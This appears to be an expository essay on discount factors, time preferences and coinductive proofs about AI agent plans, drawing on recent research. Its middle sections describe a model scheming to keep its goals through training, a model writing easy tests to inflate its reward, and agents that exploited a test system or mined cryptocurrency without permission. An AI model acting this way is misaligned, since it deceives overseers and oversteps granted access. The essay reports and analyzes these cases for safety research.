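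Researchers can also change a model's time preference after training. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a direction in the Qwen model's internal activity that corresponds to a preference for the long term. Adding this direction while the model was running multiplied the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4. At slightly higher strengths, output quality declined. The training settings did not change, so they alone cannot determine the preference.

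### Discount factors from job searches

Another approach is to infer a discount factor from a model's decisions. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, gave language models a job search task. Each day, the model receives an unemployment benefit and a wage offer. If it accepts, it earns that wage every day from then on. The process also has a fixed chance of ending each day, which lowers the effective discount factor, as described in the first section.

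A simple example shows how the inference works. Suppose the benefit is 50 a day and each offer is equally likely to be 90 or 100. Accepting 90 is worth 90/(1 − β), where β is the effective discount factor. Turning down 90 until an offer of 100 arrives is worth

50/((1 − β)(1 − β/2)).

Waiting is better if the effective discount factor β is above 8/9, or about 0.889, so a model that rejects 90 must have a β at least that high. If the process has a 5% chance of ending each day, the model's own discount factor must be at least 0.936.

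Cook and colleagues expected language models to be impatient, because their training rewards answers that satisfy a user quickly. Before estimating a discount factor, they checked whether each model had a clear wage threshold above which it accepted offers. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, nearly always did. The smallest model, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost every offer. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a permanent wage below the benefit, which is a mistake at any discount factor.

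Many models also recognized the task as a well-known economic model, so their answers may partly reflect textbook knowledge of how a worker should search. Cook and colleagues tried to reduce this by presenting the same problem as a market trade, but the wording also affected the models' choices.

### From stated preferences to games

A model can show one preference in a questionnaire and another in a game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared the two in Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models weighted a partner's payoff about as much as their own in 15 choice tests, but gave it almost no weight in three games about shared resources.

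The difference remained in the last round of each game, when there was no future to discount or plan for, so poor planning can't fully explain it. The tests concerned generosity and the environment, but the result is also a reason not to use a questionnaire about money and delay to predict whether an agent will build up resources.

Abels and colleagues also show why short-sighted behavior is hard to interpret. In their model, the probability of choosing an action a is

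P(a) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω) · p_full(a) + ω · p_one(a)] + ε/n.

Here ε is the chance that the agent chooses at random among the n actions, and ω is the chance that it considers only the current round. The term p_one describes its choices in that case, while p_full describes its choices when it considers every remaining round, discounting later ones by δ. An agent may neglect the future because it discounts later payoffs or because it sometimes fails to consider them. A low contribution to a shared fund could also mean that it cares little about others. Abels and colleagues estimate all these factors together but acknowledge that the data can't separate them uniquely.

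Their games lasted at most five rounds. At δ = 0.99, a payoff in the fifth round is worth 96% as much as the same payoff in the first, so such games can barely distinguish this agent from one that doesn't discount. In the endless contests described earlier, the same small difference in discounting could decide whether two agents kept fighting.

Users can specify an agent's patience in the prompt. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the instructions give a buyer and a seller their discount factors. The paper distinguishes this strategic patience from the economic patience of the company that an agent represents. If the prompt sets a discount factor of 0.9 per round, a deal five rounds later is worth 59% as much as the same deal now. But five rounds of messages may take less than a minute, and that delay costs the company almost nothing.

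The horizon in a prompt can also affect an agent's behavior. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) simulated eBay-style auctions with GPT-4o. In auctions with a fixed end, 63% of the decisive bids came in the last scheduled period, compared with only 7% when a late bid extended the auction. People on eBay and early Amazon showed the same tendency. The model therefore responded to how the current auction ended, whatever episodes it had seen in training.

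### Goals beyond the episode

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why an agent could acquire goals that extend beyond an episode, even if training ignores everything after it. He defines the episode as the period over which training actively pressures a model to optimize. This period can be longer than what developers call an episode if the results of one run affect the rewards in the next.

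Carlsmith describes two ways a model could come to care about what happens after an episode ends. First, goals don't automatically have time limits. An agent that earns reward for profit may come to value profit at any date, and if nothing it does in training affects profit after the episode, it will behave just like an agent that values profit only until the episode ends. Second, a model that has a long-term goal and understands it is in training may try to earn a high reward so that training leaves the goal unchanged. Training could then reinforce the goal.

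Training works against a long-term goal when pursuing that goal reduces reward within the episode. Developers could test for such a goal by offering an agent 10 units after the episode in exchange for 1 unit now, and penalizing it for accepting. Carlsmith considers this kind of training more promising before a model understands its situation. Once it understands, a model with long-term goals might refuse the offer because it recognizes the test.

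Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind took another approach in *MONA* (2025), whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary training with γ = 1, the credit for an action includes all the rewards that follow:

rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

In MONA, the credit is only the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of the action:

rₜ + approvalₜ.

The overseer considers how useful the action is likely to be later, but the agent gets no extra reward if the action turns out to be useful in a way the overseer did not foresee. This amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0 and adding the overseer's judgment to the reward.

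In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded the model for passing its own tests, so it learned to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, the success of the later program no longer affected the credit for the tests, and the model did not learn to make them too easy.

An agent trained with MONA has no incentive to take a useful early step if the overseer doesn't understand why it is useful. MONA also removes only the incentive to prepare for later rewards. By Carlsmith's first argument, the agent could still acquire a goal that has no time limit, as long as the goal never led it to take steps that the overseer disapproved of in training.

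### Gathering resources during a task

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tested whether models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals than models trained mainly on human feedback. In some cases, a model told to make money also tried to copy itself. But the models differed in more than their training methods, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference in behavior.

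OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a case from a real system. In a security exercise, the computer that the model was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a fault in the test system and gained access to the software that managed the exercise. Nobody had meant to give it this access, but it used the access immediately to get the answer and finish its task.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an agent called ROME from a team linked to Alibaba, describes a case that is harder to explain by the needs of the task. After security alerts, the developers discovered that the agent, without being told to do either, had used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside server.

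Both cases show that an agent can gather resources without permission during a finite task, but neither shows that the agent gives any weight to what happens after the task. In the OpenAI case, a goal limited to the episode explains everything the model did. Cryptocurrency would be more useful to an agent with a longer horizon, but ROME's developers reported no plan for using it, and the behavior could have been a by-product of exploration during training. Stronger evidence of a longer horizon would be an agent that repeatedly gave up reward within a task to gain something it could use only afterwards.

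### Sunk costs without a rival

Language models can also keep spending because of what they have already spent. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, which is different from escalation between rivals. In Shubik's dollar auction with 5-cent steps, overtaking the rival costs another 10 cents, so it is worthwhile if the rival has at least a 10% chance of stopping next. That threshold is the same whether the agent has already bid 10 cents or $2. An agent with a sunk-cost bias would be more willing to continue after bidding $2, even with the same chance of winning.

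Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, looked for this bias in 6,500 trials with OpenAI's o4-mini. In the first study, the model divided $20 million between two divisions of a company, one of which had already received money. When that division had done badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million if it had made the first investment itself, and $5.18 million if somebody else had. However, people in the original version of this experiment invested most in a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

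In the second study, the model advised an executive and never supported putting more money into a division that had declined. Its other advice is harder to understand. According to the published figures, it supported moving money to the other division in 85.8% of cases after the first had recovered, but in only 12.6% after the first had declined.

The two remaining studies found more escalation:

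- When two copies of the model discussed a failing investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of cases. When one copy made the decision and the other only advised, the rate was 46.2%.
- When the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years, it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget on average.

Neither result is clear evidence of a sunk-cost bias. The figures for the first are inconsistent. One division's average share of the money is reported as 46.2% for one group and 99.2% for the other, but 48.7% for both together. The groups were almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about 73%. In the second, the executive owned stock options in the failing division and was worried about losing their job, so investing there could have served their own interests.

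None of the four studies included a rival that could give up, so they can't show whether a language model would escalate in the way Lescanne describes. A test would need to vary the amount an agent has already spent separately from the chance that its rival will stop. An agent that responds only to the amount spent has a sunk-cost bias, while one that responds only to the rival's chance of stopping would fit the reasoning behind the equilibria.

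### The missing auction experiment

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews 15 comparisons of language models with people in strategic games. As of May 2026, Teo found none that used an all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids, or a Tullock contest, in which a player's chance of winning depends on its share of total spending.

The closest experiment published since then is Ferraz and Houf's, from September 2026. It used an all-pay auction, but its trained agents could not read instructions or reason in words. Shah and colleagues studied auctions involving language models, but losing bidders did not have to pay in any of them.

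Teo theorizes that language models reproduce the textbook solution in familiar games, while people depart from it because their ability to calculate is limited. But the endless dollar auction has no single textbook solution, so the theory doesn't predict whether a model would repeat the argument for never bidding, follow one of the two one-sided equilibria, or randomize.

Evidence from ordinary auctions also only partly supports the theory. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly as theory recommends in the simpler formats. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not, even in the second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and the textbook advice is to bid what the item is worth to the bidder. Those two models tended to bid too little, whereas people usually bid too much.

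Language models can also misjudge their opponents in a Colonel Blotto game, where players divide a fixed budget among several battlefields. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people did better than language models in a tournament of this kind because the models' plans were less suited to what the other players did. But the budget was fixed, so nobody could escalate.

Without a direct comparison, we can't say whether language models escalate more or less than people. Models that underbid in ordinary auctions might quit early, but a model that misjudges its opponent might keep bidding because it expects the opponent to quit. We also don't know whether a longer horizon or a higher discount factor in the prompt would change how long a model keeps bidding. We can't infer this from the models' own time preferences, because in the random equilibrium, making fairly patient agents even more patient hardly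 lengthens the average contest for a fixed prize.

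## When a coinductive argument about an agent's plans is sound

A plan for an endless task has infinitely many alternatives, so nobody can compare it with each of them. The usual shortcut is a one-step check, which changes a single choice, keeps the rest of the plan the same and compares the results. The plan passes if no single change at any position helps. A coinductive proof about a plan works in much the same way, since it examines one step and assumes the claim holds for the rest of the plan.

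The one-step check can miss a serious mistake. Suppose an agent chooses at every step whether to stop or continue. It gets a reward of 0 if it ever stops and 1 if it continues forever. Under the plan "always stop", it gets 0, and if it changes one choice to "continue", it stops at the next step and still gets 0. Changing a thousand choices doesn't help either, because the agent still stops after them. The plan therefore passes every one-step check, even though the agent could get 1 by never stopping.

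### Continuity at infinity

The check fails here because no finite stretch of play settles the payoff. An agent that continues for a million steps and then stops gets 0, while one that never stops gets 1, although the two behave identically for a million steps. Game theorists call payoffs continuous at infinity if this can't happen. Write u(h) for the payoff from a course of play h. The condition is that

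max |u(h) − u(h′)| → 0 as N increases,

where the maximum covers all pairs h and h′ that agree for the first N steps.

When rewards lie between 0 and M, the bound γᴺM/(1 − γ) given earlier shows that discounting guarantees continuity at infinity. The steps beyond N carry a fraction γᴺ of the total weight, so at γ = 0.99, less than 1% of the weight lies beyond the first 459 steps.

| γ | Steps that carry 99% of the weight | Most that later steps can add, with rewards between 0 and 1 |
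|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 46,050 | 100 |

The remaining 1% is not always negligible. At γ = 0.9999, it can be worth as much as 100 steps of the highest possible reward, which is more than most single choices are worth.

With this condition, a plan that passes every one-step check is optimal. The proof supposes the opposite and reaches a contradiction.

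1. Suppose a plan passes every check, but some other plan beats it by an amount g.
2. Choose N so large that the steps after N can change the value by less than g/2.
3. Follow the better plan for N steps and the original plan afterwards. This mixed plan still beats the original by more than g/2.
4. The mixed plan's last change is a single change to the original plan from that position onward, so undoing it loses nothing. The same is then true of the change before it, and so on back to the first.
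5. Once all the changes are undone, the mixed plan is the original plan, which can't beat itself.

Step 4 applies backward induction to the changes instead of the game. In the stopping example, step 2 is impossible because no N makes the steps after it unimportant. A tail condition isn't necessary if the agent makes only finitely many choices in any course of play, since there is always a last change to undo.

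### Cutting a discounted game short

Continuity at infinity also partly justifies the method that Lescanne criticized, which is to solve an endless game by cutting it short. *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2008; first published in 1983) showed that, under this condition, the subgame perfect equilibria of an endless game are limits of approximate equilibria of shortened games. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating, and ε approaches zero as the shortened games get longer.

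The contest for a prize of 10, in which each move reduces the mover's payoff by 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, shows why the approximation matters. Suppose we cut the contest off after A's move at step 100, and A wins if it continues there. Of the two one-sided equilibria, only the one in which A always continues remains exact. The other does not, because A could gain 8 by continuing at its last move. Discounted to the start, that gain is only about 0.0002, so this profile is still an approximate equilibrium.

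Mutual restraint in the arms race is also an approximate equilibrium. Backward induction from a known last step rules it out only because a player can gain 1 by building at that step. After 100 steps at a discount factor of 0.9, that gain is worth about 0.00003 at the start.

When the tail condition holds, induction and coinduction therefore nearly agree. Solving a shortened game misses some equilibria of the endless one only because even a tiny gain rules out a profile. But the gain is tiny only when measured from the starting point. If A reaches its last move in the shortened contest, it can gain the full 8, and it has no reason to ignore that.

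The same condition helps guarantee that an equilibrium exists. He and Sun (2020) credit Fudenberg and Levine with proving this for endless games with finitely many actions. Without such a condition, even a single agent may have no best plan, as with the wine that keeps improving.

### One deviation at a time, without discounting

Abramsky and Winschel prove a version of the one-step principle that needs neither discounting nor continuity. In their one-deviation principle, a terminating profile is a subgame perfect equilibrium exactly when no player can gain by changing one choice. The apparent improvement on the standard theorem depends largely on how they define equilibrium.

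Their definition, like Lescanne and Perrinel's, compares the two choices at each position. This is already a one-step check, so the proof only has to match each single change with the position where it occurs. Under the textbook definition, a strategy must also do at least as well as strategies that differ from it at infinitely many positions. Proving this is the difficult part of the standard theorem, and it is the step that uses continuity.

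The framework also assigns no payoff to endless play. In the stopping example, the plan that would beat "always stop" is therefore left out of the comparison, and "always stop" counts as an equilibrium.

Suppose one player deviates in any way from a terminating profile that passes every one-step check. If play still ends, only finitely many of the player's changes affected it, and undoing them from last to first shows that the player gained nothing. A profitable deviation must therefore make play endless. So the one-deviation principle agrees with the textbook definition as long as endless play is never better for the deviating player than following the profile.

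The undiscounted dollar auction meets this requirement because endless bidding costs more than any finite loss, so the result about its two one-sided equilibria holds. The 0,1-game meets it if endless play is worth 0. But if endless play counts as a draw worth 1/2 to each player, the player that plans to stop could gain 1/2 by never stopping, and no one-step check would detect this.

### Conserving and equalizing plans

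The checks so far compare a changed choice with the plan's own value. Another kind of check compares each choice with V*, the best value that any plan can achieve. A plan is conserving if none of its choices gives up any of this value. In a decision process, this means that at every state s the plan reaches,

V*(s) = r + γ · E[V*(next state)],

where r is the reward for the planned choice and E is an average over chance.

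A conserving plan can be worthless. The investment fund from earlier starts with 1 unit and grows by a factor of exactly 1/γ at each step. The agent gets a value of 1 no matter when it spends the fund, so waiting loses no value at any step. "Never spend" is therefore a conserving plan, but an agent that follows it gets 0.

In their 1965 theory of gambling, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage identified the missing requirement, which is that the plan must also be equalizing. For rewards that are never negative, this means that the best achievable value still ahead, discounted to the present, shrinks to zero as the plan proceeds. A plan is optimal exactly when it is both conserving and equalizing. "Never spend" is not equalizing, because a value of 1 always remains ahead and the agent never collects it. (The transversality condition excludes similar plans in growth theory.)

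Each check catches a mistake that the other misses. "Always stop" passes the check against its own value, but it isn't conserving, because stopping gives up a possible 1. "Never spend" is conserving, but spending now would bring 1 instead of 0, so it fails the check against its own value.

When rewards are bounded by M and γ is below 1, both checks are reliable. The value ahead is at most M/(1 − γ) at any step, so the value remaining after t steps, discounted to the start, is at most γᵗM/(1 − γ). This bound shrinks to zero as t grows, whatever the plan. Every plan is therefore equalizing, and any conserving plan is optimal.

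### Contraction coinduction

Discounting also makes possible a form of coinduction that deals directly with values. Suppose an agent follows a fixed plan, and v is an estimate of what each state is worth. A better estimate adds the present reward to the discounted estimate for the next state:

F(v)(s) = r(s) + γ · E[v(next state)].

If two estimates differ by at most d, applying F to both leaves them at most γd apart. A map that shrinks distances this way is called a contraction. Repeatedly applying F to any bounded estimate, whether too low or too high, leads to the plan's true value. This value is the only bounded fixed point, so the least and greatest fixed points coincide.

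The same is true of the equation for the best achievable value. Feys and Hansen (2019), in *(Co)Algebraic Techniques for Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a classic result that this value is the equation's only bounded solution. Without the bound, other solutions are possible. Suppose an asset never pays anything, but its price rises by a factor of 1/γ at every step. Today's price always equals tomorrow's discounted price, so a trader who looks one step ahead finds every price justified. The asset is still worthless, and only a limit on values can rule out this kind of bubble.

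Kozen and Ruozzi (2009), in *Applications of Metric Coinduction*, turn contractions into a general rule of proof. To show that the solution has some property, it is enough to show three things:

- some estimate has the property
- F preserves it
- the property is closed, meaning that if every estimate in a converging sequence has it, so does the limit

The requirement that the property be closed is easy to overlook. If an agent waits forever without reward at γ = 0.9, then F(v) = 0.9v. An initial estimate of 1 becomes 0.9, then 0.81 and so on. Every estimate is greater than 0, but the true value is 0. The property "greater than 0" is not closed, although "at least 0" is. The rule can therefore be used to prove that one plan is at least as good as another, but proving that it is strictly better requires something more, such as a definite margin.

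Feys, Hansen and Moss (2018), in *Long-term values in markov decision processes, (Co)algebraically*, introduced a version for comparing plans, which they call contraction coinduction. It applies when F also preserves order, so that raising an estimate never lowers the result:

- if v ≤ F(v) in every state, the true value is at least v
- if F(v) ≤ v in every state, the true value is at most v

In a simple two-state example, an agent has either a small computer or a large one. With the small one, it can either earn 1 per step or use the step to try to upgrade, which earns nothing and succeeds half the time. The large one earns 2 per step forever. At γ = 0.9, an agent that never tries to upgrade gets a value of 10 with the small computer and 20 with the large one.

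Now let F describe the plan of always upgrading. Starting from the estimates 10 and 20, F gives the small computer a value of

0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 20) = 13.5

and leaves the large one at 20. Neither estimate has fallen, so always upgrading is at least as good as never upgrading. Further applications give the small computer 15.1, then 15.8, and approach a true value of about 16.4.

The second half of the rule gives an upper limit on what any plan can achieve. Here F takes the better of the two choices at each state. If we guess a value of 17 for the small computer and 20 for the large one, using the small computer gives 1 + 0.9 × 17 = 16.3, and upgrading gives 0.9 × (8.5 + 10) = 16.65. Both are below 17, and the large computer's value stays at 20, so no plan that starts with the small computer can have a value above 17. Both calculations cover only one step ahead.

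Feys and colleagues use the rule to explain policy improvement, in which an algorithm changes a plan wherever a one-step comparison favors a different action. If rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, these changes can't lower the plan's long-term value.

Kozen and Ruozzi's proofs also cover plans that are only nearly optimal. If no choice falls short of the best achievable value by more than η, the whole plan falls short by at most η/(1 − γ). This bound is useful for learned agents, which are rarely optimal, but it weakens as the horizon lengthens. A shortfall of 0.01 at each step can add up to 1 at γ = 0.99 and to 10 at γ = 0.999.

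*CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) uses contraction coinduction to check two standard algorithms, value iteration and policy iteration, with the proof assistant Coq. Value iteration starts with an estimate of 0 for every state and applies the best-choice version of F until the estimates hardly change. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a plan and improving it. The proofs show that both algorithms converge to the best stationary policy, meaning the best one that always takes the same action in the same state.

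These proofs assume finitely many states and known probabilities. Vajjha and colleagues also point out that real algorithms stop after a finite time, so they prove a separate result for a fixed number of steps that doesn't require stationary policies. Neither result shows that a neural network trained on samples will end up with a good plan.

### Recent coalgebraic work on reinforcement learning

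A coalgebra describes a system, such as a stream or a strategy profile, by what it does now and what can come next. Since 2025, several papers have described reinforcement learning in these terms.

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras*, Mahadevan (2025) aims to extend metric coinduction from known decision processes to methods that learn from samples, such as Q-learning. These methods often update one estimate at a time, in no fixed order and sometimes with outdated information. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis's older convergence theorem for such updates uses a sequence of nested sets that shrink toward the solutions. Mahadevan suggests that the theorem's conditions make the update map eventually contractive, so coinduction can replace the inductive proof.

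The suggestion seems to need a further assumption. For example, one map leaves every number between 0 and 1 unchanged and halves the distance from any larger number to 1. It satisfies the theorem's conditions on the intervals from 0 to 2, 0 to 1.5, 0 to 1.25 and so on. But every number between 0 and 1 is a fixed point, whereas a contraction in an ordinary metric space has only one.

A later paper, *Universal Decision Learners* (Mahadevan, 2026), derives the usual equation for discounted decision processes from a general construction in category theory. It distinguishes more explicitly between this construction, which assembles a global decision from local requirements, and the separate proof that the update is a contraction, which is needed to show that repeated updates converge. The categorical language makes algorithms easier to compare, but it does not remove the need for a tail condition.

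Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, ask when step-by-step evaluation is possible at all. They identify three conditions:

- a summary of the past contains everything relevant to what happens next
- the total return can be built up one step at a time
- the agent's treatment of uncertainty is compatible with both

An ordinary discounted sum with risk-neutral averaging satisfies these conditions. An agent that judges a plan by the average of its worst 5% of outcomes generally violates the third condition, because the worst outcomes of the whole plan need not be the worst at each step. Researchers can sometimes restore step-by-step evaluation by changing the probabilities, but the right change depends on the returns of the whole plan.

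### The procrastination paradox

In the examples so far, the mistake lay in a plan's value. The procrastination paradox concerns an agent's reasoning about what it will do. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing, in which case it faces exactly the same choice at the next step. It reasons as follows:

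1. Suppose I do nothing now.
2. At the next step, I will either press the button or have found an argument that it will still get pressed later.
3. In both cases, the button gets pressed.
4. So I can do nothing now.

The agent reasons the same way at every step, so the button never gets pressed.

"The button gets pressed eventually" is an inductive property, like "play ends", so a proof of it has to start from an actual press. The agent treats the property as if it were coinductive and considers it proved if there is no step at which it fails.

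In Dubins and Savage's terms, waiting forever is conserving, because pressing later is worth as much as pressing now, but it is not equalizing. The error also appears in the equation for the value v of waiting forever, v = γv. When γ is below 1, the only solution is 0, but when γ = 1, every number is a solution, including the 1 that the agent expects.

A step-by-step proof can establish that an event eventually happens if the proof reaches the event. Abramsky and Winschel's proof rule follows a strategy profile for a finite number of moves and treats everything after them as unknown. Two moves are enough to show that the bidding ends if A always stops and B always bids, but no number is enough if both always bid. An agent's plan passes this kind of test if it is to press the button within ten steps, but not if it is only to press it "later".

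Discounting removes the paradox when waiting reduces the discounted value of a press. If a press is worth 1 when it happens and γ is 0.99, pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.99. But if the value of a press grows by a factor of 1/γ per step, waiting no longer reduces its discounted value, and the paradox returns.

### Successors that trust one another

Fallenstein and Soares use the paradox to study agents that can rewrite themselves. Their agent has a safe default action and a component that suggests alternatives. It accepts an alternative only if there is a formal proof that the alternative is at least as good as the default. If the alternative is to create a successor with the same design, the agent has to establish that whatever the successor proves is true.

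It is difficult to justify an agent's trust in its own proof system. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that X is true whenever X is provable in that system, then it can prove X. An agent that trusted its system in this way about every claim could therefore prove anything, including that procrastination is harmless. Without that trust, the agent presses the button, but it also can't approve harmless changes to itself. Fallenstein and Soares call this inability the Löbian obstacle.

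One partial solution is to give each successor a slightly weaker proof system, which the agent can trust. Each rewrite uses up one level of strength, so an agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites.

The more promising solution limits the kinds of claims on which the agent trusts its successor. Fallenstein had constructed an endless sequence of sound proof systems in which each system proves that the next is right about claims of the form "for every number n, this holds", where a finite calculation settles each case. "The agent never overspends" is such a claim, because we can check it up to any given step. "The button eventually gets pressed" doesn't qualify, because if it is false, no finite calculation can show that.

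A comparison between two endless plans doesn't initially have the required form, since it involves two infinite sums. Discounting solves this. Suppose the new plan brings utility uₜ at step t and the default brings wₜ, all between 0 and 1. Then "the new plan is at least as good" is equivalent to

Σ γᵗuₜ (up to T) + Σ γᵗ (after T) ≥ Σ γᵗwₜ (up to T′), for all T and T′.

The left side assigns the new plan the highest possible utility after step T, and the right side assigns the default zero utility after step T′. A new plan that is at least as good as the default passes for every pair of cutoffs, while a worse one fails for some pair because the allowance for its later steps shrinks to zero as T grows. Checking each pair takes a finite calculation if the utilities and discount weights are rational numbers that a program can compute.

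For example, suppose one plan brings 0.6 at every step and another brings 0.5, with γ = 0.9. The plans are worth 6 and 5. From the first 22 steps alone, we can't refute the claim that the second plan is at least as good. After 23 steps we can, because the first plan has already earned 5.47 and the second could reach at most 5.44.

Comparisons in this form let an agent trust an unlimited chain of successors about which plans are better. Fallenstein and Soares only outline the proof and describe a fully satisfying solution as an open problem. They also acknowledge that reasoning about the world by formal logic is unrealistic. A learned agent probably won't prove theorems about its successors, but it could still postpone a task because it expects a later version to do it. Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox also appears in a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

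### A checklist for learned agents

A coinductive argument that an agent's plan is good or safe is on firm ground if four conditions hold:

- the property is of the "always" kind
- rewards are bounded
- γ is below 1
- the same policy governs every step

**The property.** Coinduction is suitable for proving "the agent never bids more than its balance" and, when the other conditions hold, "this plan is at least as good as that one", but not "the agent will eventually stop bidding". Developers can often replace a claim of that last kind with a stricter one that has a deadline, such as "the agent stops within 50 moves". They can check this at every position by following the plan for 50 moves. This condition depends on the claim, so developers can meet it however they trained the agent.

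**Bounded rewards.** Rewards are bounded if a model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but they may not be if a trading agent earns its profit, especially if it can reinvest. If a fund grows by 10% per step and the discount factor is 0.95, the fund's discounted value still grows, so discounting alone provides no tail condition. Developers can cap the training reward, but the agent may have acquired a goal without a cap.

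**A discount factor below 1.** Schäffeler's *Theory MDP_reward*, a computer-checked theory of decision processes, assumes bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. Training often doesn't meet the second assumption. For example, developers of reasoning models commonly use γ = 1 in episodes of limited length. Within an episode, ordinary backward induction works, so coinduction is unnecessary. Beyond the episode, the agent's choices may not fit any stable discount factor. A known, constant chance of shutdown can take the place of discounting, but an uncertain one may not, because it can lead to hyperbolic weights, which can add up to infinity.

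Learned agents most clearly violate the condition that the policy stays the same, because developers retrain them. The effect on a plan's value depends on when the retraining happens. At γ = 0.99, a new policy after 459 steps affects less than 1% of the total discount weight, but one after 100 steps affects 37%. A proof about the present policy can still bound the plan's value, using the worst and best possible rewards after retraining. It can't establish that the agent will never overspend, since the next version might overspend at its first step.

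The policy can change with retraining, however. If every version keeps a positive balance positive, the balance stays positive through any number of retrainings. The contraction argument also still holds if every version preserves the property and all of them share the same bounds and discount factor. But somebody has to check that each new version meets these conditions before it runs.

Changing rules cause a similar problem. Rosas and colleagues explain that if the rules depend on the date, the date has to be part of the state. The same approach can cover a planned change in the law or a scheduled update to a rival agent. In principle, the state could include the agent's entire history to cover everything, but then no two positions would be the same, and the proof would lose the repetition that makes it manageable. A change that nobody foresaw isn't in the model.

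Even an unchanged policy can remain suboptimal if the agent can't see its earlier choices. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe an agent that chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, red is better each time, so "always red" passes every one-step check. Demski and colleagues have to rule out such cases by assumption to prove that an agent choosing one action at a time has no reason to modify itself, and they consider the assumption too strong. Discounting can't help, since the problem has only two steps. To avoid the problem, the agent would have to choose its whole policy at once or remember its first choice.
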